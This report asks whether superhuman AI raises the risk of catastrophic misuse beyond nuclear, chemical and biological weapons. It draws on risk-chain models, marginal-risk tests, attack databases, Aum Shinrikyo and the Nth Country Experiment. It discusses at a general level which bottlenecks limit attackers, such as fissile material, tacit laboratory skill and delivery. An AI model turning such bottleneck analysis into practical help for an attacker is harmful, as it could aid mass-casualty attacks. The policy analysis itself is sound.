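# Does superhuman AI raise the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond that of nuclear, chemical and other dual-use technologies?

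## What would it mean for AI to raise the risk from other technologies?

People have been able to destroy cities with nuclear bombs since 1945. They can also kill with poison gas or laboratory-grown germs, shut down hospitals and power grids by hacking, and wage war with conventional armies. They may one day be able to do similar harm by deliberately interfering with the climate. Artificial intelligence (AI), by contrast, is a general tool for mental work. The concern is that it could make a government, a terrorist group or a single person more likely to cause a catastrophe by one of these other means. This kind of misuse, in which a person decides to do harm and AI helps, is separate from the fear that an AI system might escape human control and act against people by itself.

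The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded in 1945 by builders of the first atomic bombs, says in *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI alters the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". But a claim about change must specify what is changing and what it is being compared with.

### Terms

Catastrophic misuse here means deliberately using a technology in a way that kills many thousands of people or does comparable damage. Authors use different thresholds. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global political order, as examples of catastrophe. A nerve gas attack that killed 20,000 people would meet the definition used here but fall far short of Chin's death toll. Chin treats existential risk, the risk of destroying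 humanity's long-term potential, as a small and extreme part of catastrophic risk.

A dual-use technology has both peaceful and destructive uses. Uranium enrichment makes reactor fuel and bomb material, and a company that prints DNA to order can supply a vaccine laboratory or a poisoner. Walsh (2024) points out in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* that such technologies are hard to govern because measures that reduce the risks would probably restrict the benefits too.

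Superhuman AI outperforms the best human experts, either in one field or in nearly all of them. Chess programs have been superhuman in the narrow sense for decades. The broad sense is close to what people often mean by "superintelligence", although the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) notes that the word has conflicting definitions. The distinction matters because a system that finds software flaws better than any human may be no help to someone who needs plutonium.

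Marginal risk, finally, is the risk that AI adds to what people could already do without it.

### The catastrophic tools argument

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, sets out the usual case for worry on its page *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*. The argument has three premises: there appear to be technologies other than AI that would endanger humanity if someone developed them, AI will markedly speed up their development, and AI will markedly widen access to them. AI Impacts concludes that AI development poses an existential risk to humanity.

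That conclusion sets a much higher bar than catastrophe. Its first premise requires technologies that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and AI Impacts offers engineered plagues and molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) as candidates. Nuclear weapons can already kill enough people to cause a catastrophe, so the first premise is true for the lower bar. The argument then depends on the other two premises, though not equally. Faster development matters for weapons that nobody has invented yet, but it matters little for the atomic bomb, because its basic design is eighty years old and the main question is who can get one.

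The same page describes several ways AI could favour destruction in particular, rather than speeding up everything at once. One is that a technology may give small groups great destructive power without giving anyone else a defence against it. Another is that AI could replace human labour. Large projects have until now needed many willing people, which is a serious obstacle when most people would refuse to join and many would try to stop the project. Genocide is the extreme case. If AI can do the work, a handful of people may be enough.

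AI Impacts also objects that AI that speeds up harmful research should speed up the research that protects against it, and that the labour argument identifies an effect without indicating its size. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a shorter statement of the case by AI Impacts, includes two further objections. Developing a catastrophic technology does not make its use highly likely, and technologies able to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

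The objection about use exposes a real gap, because all three premises concern the supply of dangerous tools and none addresses whether anyone wants to use them. If ten times as many people had access but none of the new people wanted mass death, the risk would hardly change. The argument also depends heavily on the word "markedly", which the premises don't quantify. A better argument would need to break the risk into its components.

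### Risk as a chain

A simple way to do so is to multiply four quantities:

expected harm per year = number of actors with the motive × chance that each attempts an attack in a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm done by a successful attack

An attacker has to get through every stage of an attack to succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each one. Walsh divides a biological attack into five stages: having the idea, acquiring the germ or toxin, producing enough of it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it.

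Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain of this kind to ask whether the many actors with few resources or the few with many are the greater threat. They assumed that the chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve, so weak actors nearly always fail, strong ones nearly always succeed, and the chance climbs steeply in between. They also assumed that power follows a power law, with very many weak actors and a tiny number of very strong ones. Under these assumptions, a biological attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the likelier source.

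Suppose, for illustration, that a weak actor passes any given step 10% of the time, a strong actor passes it 90% of the time, and there are a thousand weak actors for each strong one. If an attack takes five steps, the strong actor succeeds 59% of the time and each weak actor succeeds once in 100,000 tries, so the thousand weak actors together average 0.01 successes to the strong actor's 0.59. If it takes one step, the weak actors average 100 successes and the strong actor 0.9. AI that removed steps would therefore increase the total number of successful attacks and make it more likely that an attacker is a weak actor. Walsh judged in 2024 that AI tools were not mature enough to replace a step reliably, but that judgement needs updating as AI systems take on longer tasks.

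Small gains at each stage of a chain also compound. OpenAI had tested whether a chatbot helped people write plans for the stages of a biological attack, compared with using the internet alone, and Walsh reports that it found no statistically significant difference. Walsh then put the scores for all five stages into a simulation and multiplied them together. The average chance of completing the whole chain was 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it. Assuming 100,000 deaths per successful attack, expected deaths per attempt rise from 500 to 1,700. An improvement of about 28% at every stage would produce that gap. The exercise shows that finding no significant effect at any one stage does not rule out an effect on the whole chain. It should not count as evidence that chatbots tripled the risk, because a high score for a written plan is a poor stand-in for success in a laboratory, and multiplying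 five noisy differences multiplies the noise as well.

Security agencies tend to use a shorter formula, which *Converging Risks* adopts: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses in machines and institutions that let a threat through. Consequence is the resulting harm. The formula shows the role of defences more clearly than the four-part chain, which includes them in the chance of success. The Federation of American Scientists uses polio as an example. The virus still exists, but vaccination cut the risk enormously by making people less vulnerable. The formula's drawback for analysing AI is that it combines intention and capability in a single term. AI might multiply what a terrorist can do without changing how many people want to be terrorists, so an analyst needs to consider the two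 separately.

A weakness of both versions is that multiplying the factors implies each can change without affecting the others. The Federation warns that its formula is a heuristic, not a literal equation, partly because attackers adapt. For example, someone who hears that an attack has become easier may be more inclined to try it. Changes in the factors can also offset each other. In Walsh's example, a more harmful strain of Salmonella would make more people ill, but it would be harder to obtain and would probably provoke a stronger public health response.

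### Compared with what?

A chatbot that explains how a pandemic virus spreads is less alarming if an encyclopaedia explains the same thing. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) base a test on this comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They designed it for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, but it works for AI in general.

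The test has six steps. An analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then sets out the risk, and next the defences, that exist without the AI model. Fourth, the analyst presents the evidence that the model adds to the risk. The analyst then considers how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk, perhaps with AI of their own, and finally states the uncertainties and assumptions.

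Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They stressed that these six were not necessarily wrong, but could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk. In their own two trials of the steps, they found that the added risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, since the models made such images easy for non-experts to produce and defences looked hard to build. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for the job and defenders could use the new ones too. That second judgement dates from February 2024 and rests on a stated assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, so it needs to be reassessed as models improve.

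The answer can depend on the choice of baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow the baseline to be the world as it stands, older technology such as web search, or a closed model that its developer can monitor and switch off. If evaluators compare each new model only with the one before, each increase in risk may look small even as the total grows large. For this report's question, the relevant baseline is what an attacker could do without AI. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that their test does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot identify dangers that nobody has thought of.

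### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. They are round figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and they estimate nothing.

Suppose 100 hostile groups each have a 2% chance of attempting a catastrophic attack in a given year, and 1% of attempts succeed. On average, there would be two attempts a year and one successful attack every fifty years. If AI doubled the number of attempts and made each one five times as likely to succeed, successful attacks would become ten times as frequent, averaging one every five years.

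Now suppose the same 100 groups try to build a nuclear bomb. Success now requires two steps. A group must first obtain fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear bomb needs, and it has a 0.1% chance of doing so. If it does, it has a 20% chance of making a working bomb.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success per attempt | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
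| General attack, no AI | 2 | 1% | 0.02 |
| General attack, AI doubles attempts and quintuples success | 4 | 5% | 0.2 |
| Nuclear attack, no AI | 2 | 0.1% × 20% = 0.02% | 0.0004 |
| Nuclear attack, AI gives perfect design help | 2 | 0.1% × 100% = 0.1% | 0.002 |

Perfect design help also makes success five times as likely, a proportional improvement no smaller than in the general case. Design help cannot add more than this, because a chance cannot exceed 100%. The result is still only one attack in 500 years because fissile material is scarce. If AI gave no design help but raised the chance of obtaining the material from 0.1% to 1%, the expected number of attacks per year would be 0.004, twice as high as with perfect design help.

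So AI matters most when it improves the factor that limits the attacker. Sandberg and Nelson similarly found that in biology, when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit.

A rare attack can still account for most of the expected deaths if it kills enough people. Before AI arrived, the nuclear bomb was fifty times rarer than the general attack, but if it killed a hundred times as many people, it would have accounted for twice as many expected deaths.

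Published models of this type give very different values. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) describes one plausible set of inputs that yields a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within a decade. BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*, a commentary from a security think tank, lists these inputs, which include just two capable groups, each with a 30% chance per year of trying to acquire a weapon or material. For the inputs to yield 29%, roughly 6% of attempts would have to end in an attack, some 300 times the invented figure above. No attack occurred in that decade, which is consistent with a 29% estimate.

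*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) explicitly includes AI in the chain for biology, where individuals or very small groups engineer a virus to start an epidemic. The chain multiplies the number of people, the share able to make a virus, the share who avoid being caught, the share who try, the chance that an epidemic takes off and the deaths that follow. In the AI scenario, a further 10% of science and engineering graduates become able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and AI also helps plan the attack. The yearly chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

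The risk rises for two reasons. The number of people able to engineer a virus without being stopped grows about elevenfold, which accounts for only about half of the increase. Righetti also assumes that people without a doctorate in laboratory biology become twice as likely to try. The chance of an epidemic taking off and the likely death toll stay the same. Overall, the risk grows only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people remain far less inclined to try than trained biologists are. The uncertainty is very wide, with a range of 0.15% to 13% for the AI scenario alone. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records, gave medians of 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it. These estimates are judgements about a hypothetical level of AI capability, and they hold only if nobody adds safeguards.

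Unlike these attackers, a state that already has nuclear weapons, such as Russia or the United States, does not need help to find plutonium or design a warhead. Those factors are already at or near 100%, so even an AI better than every living weapons designer could not meaningfully raise them. AI can make an attack by such a state more likely only by changing its decision about whether to use the weapon, for instance by persuading a leader that a first strike would go unanswered.

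## How often have nuclear, chemical and biological weapons been used, and what has limited them?

Past attacks are the baseline for judging how much AI adds to the risk. Since 1970, terrorists, cults and insurgents have used chemical, biological or radioactive materials in hundreds of attacks on people, with hundreds of recorded deaths. Governments have killed hundreds of thousands of people with the same kinds of weapons.

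### Attacks by non-state groups

The University of Maryland keeps a database of cases since 1990 in which non-state groups or individuals, usually with an ideological motive, used or planned to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Up to 2020, it recorded 565 events and 980 deaths. Chemical agents were linked to 965 of the deaths, biological agents to 19 and nuclear agents to none. This breakdown counts four people twice because they died in attacks involving more than one kind of agent.

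These totals overstate how often the weapons were used and how many people they killed. The Geneva Association's *Insurance and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risks* (2025), a review for the insurance industry that covers the years to 2023, reports that more than half of the events were plots that never became attacks. In some of the others, guns and bombs also caused deaths. Attackers released an agent in 273 cases, and the agents themselves killed 453 people, 438 in chemical attacks and 15 in biological ones. Radiological attacks, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, injured 50 people and killed nobody.

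Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes another version of the same database, which runs to 2024 and holds 593 events, 284 of them attacks or attempts. Binder, who works on the database, can confirm a death from the agent in only 65 of those 284 and puts deaths from the agents at 546. The true number is probably higher, because 28 of the attacks have no reliable death toll.

The Global Terrorism Database, which covers all kinds of terrorism but excludes mere plots, shows a similar pattern over a longer period. In *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, Tin, Granholm and colleagues (2021) found 390 such incidents in the database between 1970 and 2018, fewer than 0.3% of all terrorist attacks. They counted 930 deaths, 921 from chemical attacks and nine from biological ones. They also counted 14,167 injuries, 5,500 of them from the 1995 nerve gas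 attack on the Tokyo subway.

None of these attacks came close to causing the many thousands of deaths that define catastrophic misuse. The 546 deaths Binder counts over 35 years are less than a fifth of the toll of September 11, 2001, when the attackers used airliners as weapons. Binder also finds a general decline in events since about 2000, interrupted by surges such as the Islamic State's attacks between 2014 and 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an insurgency, so many of the attackers were fighting a war and had more people and safer bases than a terrorist cell has.

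The numbers are low partly because conventional weapons are easier to use. Binder identifies 32 plots that were abandoned, and in at least 12 of these cases the plotters planned to use conventional weapons instead. In Sydney in 2017, a cell working for the Islamic State dropped a plan for a chemical attack, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an airliner, and then went back to chemicals before police stopped it.

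Attackers with little skill can still kill on a small scale. Binder also examined people with purely criminal motives, most of whom the main database excludes. Twelve of them each killed at least five people, 203 in all, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Non-state attackers have killed tens of people but have not managed to kill thousands.

### Use by states

Governments have used chemical weapons since at least the First World War, when gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft dropped chemical weapons on the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed between 3,000 and 5,000 people, most of them civilians. In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus. The United States estimated that more than 1,400 people died and blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility. Other estimates are lower. Nazi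 Germany murdered well over a million people with poison gas in its extermination camps, although histories of chemical warfare usually treat those killings separately.

Japan's attacks on China in the 1930s and 1940s are the main modern case of biological warfare. The Japanese army spread plague, cholera and other diseases and poisoned more than a thousand village wells. Nobody has a reliable count of the dead, but estimates run as high as several hundred thousand.

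The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of the death toll by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Many of today's nuclear weapons are about ten times as destructive as those two, according to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*.

The attack on Halabja alone killed more than five times as many people as all the non-state attacks in Binder's count combined. The lowest estimate of deaths from the two atomic bombs is about 200 times Binder's total. These figures fit Sandberg and Nelson's model, in which attacks that take many difficult steps come mainly from powerful actors. They are weak evidence for it, though, because governments at war have had reasons to kill on this scale as well as the means, and we can't tell from the record how many terrorists would have done the same with the same means.

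### What a short record can prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, but 81 years is a small statistical sample. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons the "rule of three" as a simple way to interpret such a record. If a disaster has not happened in n operations, and n is above 30, the risk per operation could still plausibly be as high as 3/n.

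If the risk of nuclear use in any one year is p, the chance of n years in a row without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, a value of p is implausible if it would make the observed record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 81 years, the upper limit is therefore about 3.7% a year. At that rate, nuclear use would become more likely than not within 19 years.

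This is an upper bound, and the 81 years are also compatible with a yearly risk of 0.1% or less. The upper bound shows why a record without attacks does not refute some alarming forecasts. The 2006 model that gave a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism in a decade implies a risk of about 3.4% a year. If that rate had held throughout the 35 years covered by the Maryland database, the probability of no attack would still have been about 30%.

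The rule assumes that every year carries the same risk, but the risk of nuclear war was higher during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 than in an ordinary month. The rule also uses no information except the count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits that seem cautious can mislead when used in further calculations, and recommends using all available knowledge: "It is better to be candid than conservative." For example, someone who multiplied 3.7% by the deaths in a nuclear war would get the worst figure that the record allows and might mistake it for the expected one.

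Near misses also provide evidence about the risk of nuclear war. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) compiled 60 incidents that led to nuclear war or might have, including the Second World War. Estimating a probability from the list requires judging how close each incident came. Some experts argue that many came very close, others that none since 1945 did. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, US forces dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commander ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer refused to permit a launch, but by others a launch was never close. Baum and colleagues chose not to estimate the probability of nuclear war because too much of the answer would have been guesswork.

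Averages are also unreliable when one event can outweigh all the others. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) studied 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007. The September 11 attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest. Clauset and Woodard removed them from the data, fitted several curves to the other large attacks, and estimated an 11% to 35% chance that at least one attack of that size would happen during the period. September 11 was therefore unusual but not a statistical outlier.

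On one of their curves, an attack ten times as deadly is only about 25 times as rare, so attacks of the larger size would still account for 40% as many expected deaths as attacks of the smaller size. Averaging past death tolls would miss this, because the largest attacks may not have happened yet. However, the curve is a poor guide to biological or nuclear terrorism, because it describes bombings and shootings and can't be checked against any attack as deadly as a biological or nuclear one could be.

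Wars follow a similar pattern. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, analysed two thousand years of armed conflict and estimated that the true average death toll of a war is at least 1.5 times the recorded average.

A historical record also becomes a less reliable basis for forecasts when conditions change. The *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives the example of US presidents killed in office. There had been none by 1864, so someone forecasting from the record alone would have expected none in the next 40 years. Assassins killed Lincoln, Garfield and McKinley in that period.

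People have also overestimated the threat. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes the exercises in which US officials simulated attacks with airborne smallpox and plague between 1998 and 2005 as ranging from greatly exaggerated to hysterical. The low death toll since then is evidence that biological terrorism is not easy, but it is much weaker evidence that no attack will ever succeed, because so few people have tried. Binder lists only 28 biological attacks or attempts, none with mass casualties. By the same reasoning as before, the chance of mass casualties could still be as high as 10% per attempt. Counting attempts cannot narrow that range much further, so the details of particular attempts matter more.

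### Aum Shinrikyo

The most ambitious attempt by a non-state group came from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had decided that the cult should hasten an apocalypse. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and a team of researchers later interviewed members of the cult, some of them on death row, about what had gone wrong. The results appear in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), and Bleek drew lessons from them in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

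From 1990 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, and from 1992 it tried to make anthrax. Its members sprayed the products from trucks near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two US naval bases, among other places, but no one is known to have fallen ill.

The cult's main shortage was skill. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had trained as a virologist and had little experience with bacteria. Growing bacteria depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which written instructions convey poorly. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig at the launch of the study's first edition: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." The cult produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin, but other bacteria had contaminated at least some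 of it, and a member who fell into a vat and nearly drowned showed no sign of poisoning. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for both failures is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either organism.

Its members had evidence of this at the time, because mice exposed to the liquid stayed healthy, but they sprayed it anyway. The cult's structure helps to explain such decisions. About a dozen people around Asahara ran the programmes and carried out the attacks themselves, and CNAS reports that they exaggerated their progress to win his favour. Fear of the police also disrupted the work. In 1990, when officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult thought a crackdown had begun and dismantled its weapons facilities. But the police were lax. When neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul-smelling substance raining down from a cult building, officers took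 samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

The cult would also have struggled with delivery. A cult member said one of the sprayers "spouted like a whale", and when the equipment did work, the crews misjudged the wind. Bleek concludes that even with a potent agent, the cult would have harmed few outsiders, and its own members would almost certainly have exposed themselves first.

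Sarin suited the cult better. According to Danzig, this was because a trained chemist can rely on a recipe more than someone growing bacteria can, and because the equipment was easy to buy. The cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. CNAS counts 20 deaths from the two attacks together. The Tokyo death toll was low for a nerve agent released in packed trains because the cult had made the batch in a hurry and had only a crude way of releasing it.

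In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) took the cult's failure, despite its resources, dedicated people and strong motivation, as a sign that large-scale biological terrorism is very demanding. Bleek agrees that it is harder than public discussion often suggests, but adds that Aum failed as much through bungling as through the difficulty of the task. A more competent group might get further. Aum kept trying for years after its first failures, although Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Each crime also seems to have made the next one easier for the cult's members.

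The main successful biological attack supports the point about skill. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. Binder finds that sophisticated biological agents appear very rarely in the record, and only in crimes involving insiders.

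### The Nth Country Experiment

Aum also wanted nuclear weapons. It bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium there, but never came close to a bomb. An experiment in the 1960s helps show why a group with scientists and money would struggle to get the material for one.

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, one of the two main American nuclear weapons design centres, hired two young physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear bomb using only published literature. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the following year. The laboratory wanted to know whether an "Nth country", the next to seek a bomb, could design one without secret information. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified documents, managers kept the team strictly isolated. All communication with the supervising committee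 was in writing, so that facial expressions could not give anything away.

The physicists chose the harder of the two basic designs, partly because it interested them more. The work took them about three person-years. According to one of them, a senior Livermore scientist then told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the design was so good. That remark is a memory from decades later, and the censored official critique says that confidence in the expected yield "is unwarranted". Wellerstein guesses that the device would have yielded a few kilotons at most, if it worked at all. Documents the National Security Archive released in 2025 are more favourable. In one, a State Department official calls the design "workable",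 and in another the senior scientist calls the experiment a success. But the technical assessment that could settle the matter is still secret.

The dispute matters less than it might seem, because the physicists never had to build anything. They assumed that their imaginary country would have explosives plants, workshops and, above all, plutonium. A few people could produce the design, but making the plutonium required an industrial plant. The laboratory estimated that a typical one would cost $60 million in the money of the time, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff.

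Published knowledge was therefore not the bottleneck, but skill still mattered. The three were among the top quarter of American physics PhDs and could use the laboratory's computers. Shaping metal and explosives safely and precisely also takes hands-on skill that can't be learned from publications alone. A group that stole enough fissile material would still need that skill, and expert help would then be far more useful to it.

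### Why armed states have held back

Once a state has a nuclear arsenal, only its own decisions keep it from using the weapons. Baum and colleagues describe such a decision in terms of the state's inclination to attack and a threshold which that inclination must cross for nuclear war to begin. The inclination rises and falls with the threats the state sees. The threshold depends on leaders' attitudes, the strength of the norm against nuclear use and the other weapons available. In their model, deterrence, the fear of retaliation, lowers the inclination, while a norm against use raises the threshold.

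The history of state use suggests that deterrence matters a great deal. Japan could not retaliate in kind for the atomic bombs, nor could the Chinese villagers, the Kurds of Halabja or the people of Ghouta for the attacks on them. But the main powers in Europe held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War and did not use them against each other on the battlefield. The First World War is the exception, since both sides had gas and kept using it. Gas was not decisive in that war, and neither side could threaten destruction on the scale of nuclear retaliation. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

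Deterrence does not fully explain why states have held back. In Vietnam, the United States fought an enemy that had no nuclear weapons and still did not use its own, though concern about the Soviet Union and China was part of the reason. Norms, which treaties have since reinforced, make such use politically damaging. States have a further reason to avoid biological weapons, which can infect the attacker's own side, as reportedly happened to Japanese troops in China in 1942.

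Norms do less to restrain non-state groups that seek mass death. Bleek sees little sign that moral inhibitions held Aum back once its leaders had begun to kill. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* argues that the Tokyo attack weakened a long-standing taboo. If so, the effect on others was limited, given that the number of events has fallen since about 2000.

The table gives a judgement, based on the cases above, of what has limited each technology most.

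| Technology | Attacker | Main limiting factor | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Non-state group | Material: fissile material is scarce and costly to make | Tacit knowledge needed to build a working device |
| Nuclear | State without the bomb | Material: producing it takes an industry | Norms and treaties; pressure from other states |
| Nuclear | Nuclear-armed state | Deterrence | Norms |
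| Biological | Non-state group | Tacit knowledge | Material, in the form of a dangerous strain; delivery |
| Biological | State | Norms | Deterrence; germs that may spread to its own side |
| Chemical | Non-state group | Delivery to large numbers of people | Material of sufficient quantity and purity; tacit knowledge |
| Chemical | State | Deterrence, where the victim can retaliate | Norms |

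## Who wants to cause mass death, and does AI add to their number?

Scarce plutonium and the need for laboratory skill hold back only people who want a weapon that can cause mass death. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, argued that a dangerous technology causes a catastrophe only in the hands of someone who would use it, through malice or by mistake, and that scholars had neglected these people. Some non-state groups and lone attackers want mass death for its own sake, some would accept it as a means to another goal, and others have goals that it would defeat.

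### Who would want it

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) examine who might want to wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation. They consider it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful do, out of despair, delusion or a private system of belief. Groups with this aim are rarer, because few ideologies call for the end of the world, and a group needs one that can spread so that its members share the aim.

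The most familiar of these beliefs is that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Aum Shinrikyo held this belief, which becomes dangerous when followers think they must bring about the end themselves. Extreme environmentalism can lead to a similar conclusion. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* printed an appeal for research on a virus that would kill only humans. A group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the planet with a chosen few. Kallenborn and Ackerman also include a strict form of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most, because it could make ending all human life seem kind. They knew of no attackers who had explicitly adopted it. But Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe a similar belief called efilism, which holds that all life should end so that nothing suffers. They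 report that it has motivated mass shootings and that efilists have used chatbots to plan attacks.

Someone can want thousands of deaths without wanting human extinction, so more people must seek catastrophe, as defined here, than extinction. The FBI now has a category for "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society at large and want it to collapse. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, such people and apocalyptic cults pose a greater biological threat than ordinary terrorist groups, because they have no supporters whose lives they would want to spare.

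Statistical evidence also suggests that belief is an important factor. McCann (2024), in *Outbreak*, combined the Maryland database with others to compare people and groups that had pursued biological weapons between 1990 and 2016 with those that had not. In a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, the type of actor and its ideology were the best predictors of pursuit. Pursuit was rare. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, reports 107 events up to 2016 in which someone used a biological agent or planned to, or about four or five a year. This count overstates the number of people who wanted mass death, since a person may seek a toxin to poison one enemy.

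Al-Qaeda is the clearest example of a group that would accept mass death as a means. It killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, and put significant resources into chemical and biological research in the years around that attack, but it never showed that it had a usable weapon. The choice of weapon matters to such groups. CSIS points out that even the Islamic State has constituents and would not want large numbers of them to fall ill. A pandemic could spread to them, whereas a nerve agent stays roughly where the attacker releases it. *Going Viral*, an analysis of COVID-19's implications for bioterrorism, therefore predicts that the pandemic will have made biological weapons more attractive to some apocalyptic groups and less attractive to others.

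Most terrorists have narrower goals, such as independence for a region or a change in abortion law. Causing mass death would alienate the public they hope to win over, and a better weapon doesn't change that.

### Why terrorists keep to guns and bombs

Some terrorism researchers doubt that generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, will transform the threat. They reach this view by assessing the technology's capability, availability and effect.

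So far, AI has added to terrorists' capability mainly by saving them time. A chatbot can quickly gather public information about a building, but attackers have researched targets online for years. Chatbots also make errors, which is a serious drawback in instructions for mixing explosives. Chemical and biological weapons still take a great deal of skill, and sceptics see little evidence that a chatbot's answers can lead to new methods of attack.

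AI does best on availability, because chatbots are cheap or free and people can use them without training. But few people are online in some countries that face severe terrorist threats. In 2025, only 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique used the internet.

Effect is whether the tool achieves what terrorists want, which includes fear and attention as well as deaths. AI can produce propaganda in bulk, but it also helps everyone else produce more material, all of which competes for people's limited attention. A movement that claims religious authority may also look foolish if a machine writes its sermons. Broekaert and Clarke report that in June 2025 a magazine of the Islamic State's Afghan branch declared AI a personal duty for every Muslim, and that its publisher soon retracted the statement as a mistake.

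The history of terrorist technology mostly supports the sceptics. CSIS reports that guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and explains that a failed experiment can waste scarce money and expose a network to the police. When terrorists innovate, they tend to find new uses for ordinary things. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA timed its bombs with cheap clockwork timers made to remind motorists when their parking would run out. By contrast, nobody has yet confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, although officials have warned of cyberterrorism since at least 2009.

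Recent attack counts in the European Union don't look like the start of an AI-driven wave of terrorism, though they are too small to establish a trend. Europol's annual terrorism report, *EU TE-SAT 2026*, lists 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in 2025, mostly by lone actors or small cells. The total for 2024 was 58, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) found that terrorists had been relatively slow to adopt AI and used it mainly to improve what they already did.

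### What present habits cannot show

The main reply to the sceptics is that terrorists choose familiar weapons partly because the alternatives are hard. If AI made unconventional weapons easier, some of the plotters in Binder's data who switched to conventional ones might not have done so. Broekaert and Clarke recall that many analysts dismissed early warnings about drones because they pictured terrorists trying to copy large American military aircraft, but the Islamic State adapted small drones instead.

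This reply has a limit, because AI can make both bombs and biological weapons easier to build. A group that only wants a deadly attack has no reason to switch from bombs if both become easier to the same degree. But a pipe bomb is no substitute for someone who wants to kill tens of thousands of people. Making biological weapons easier to build therefore matters most for the rare people who want mass death as an end in itself.

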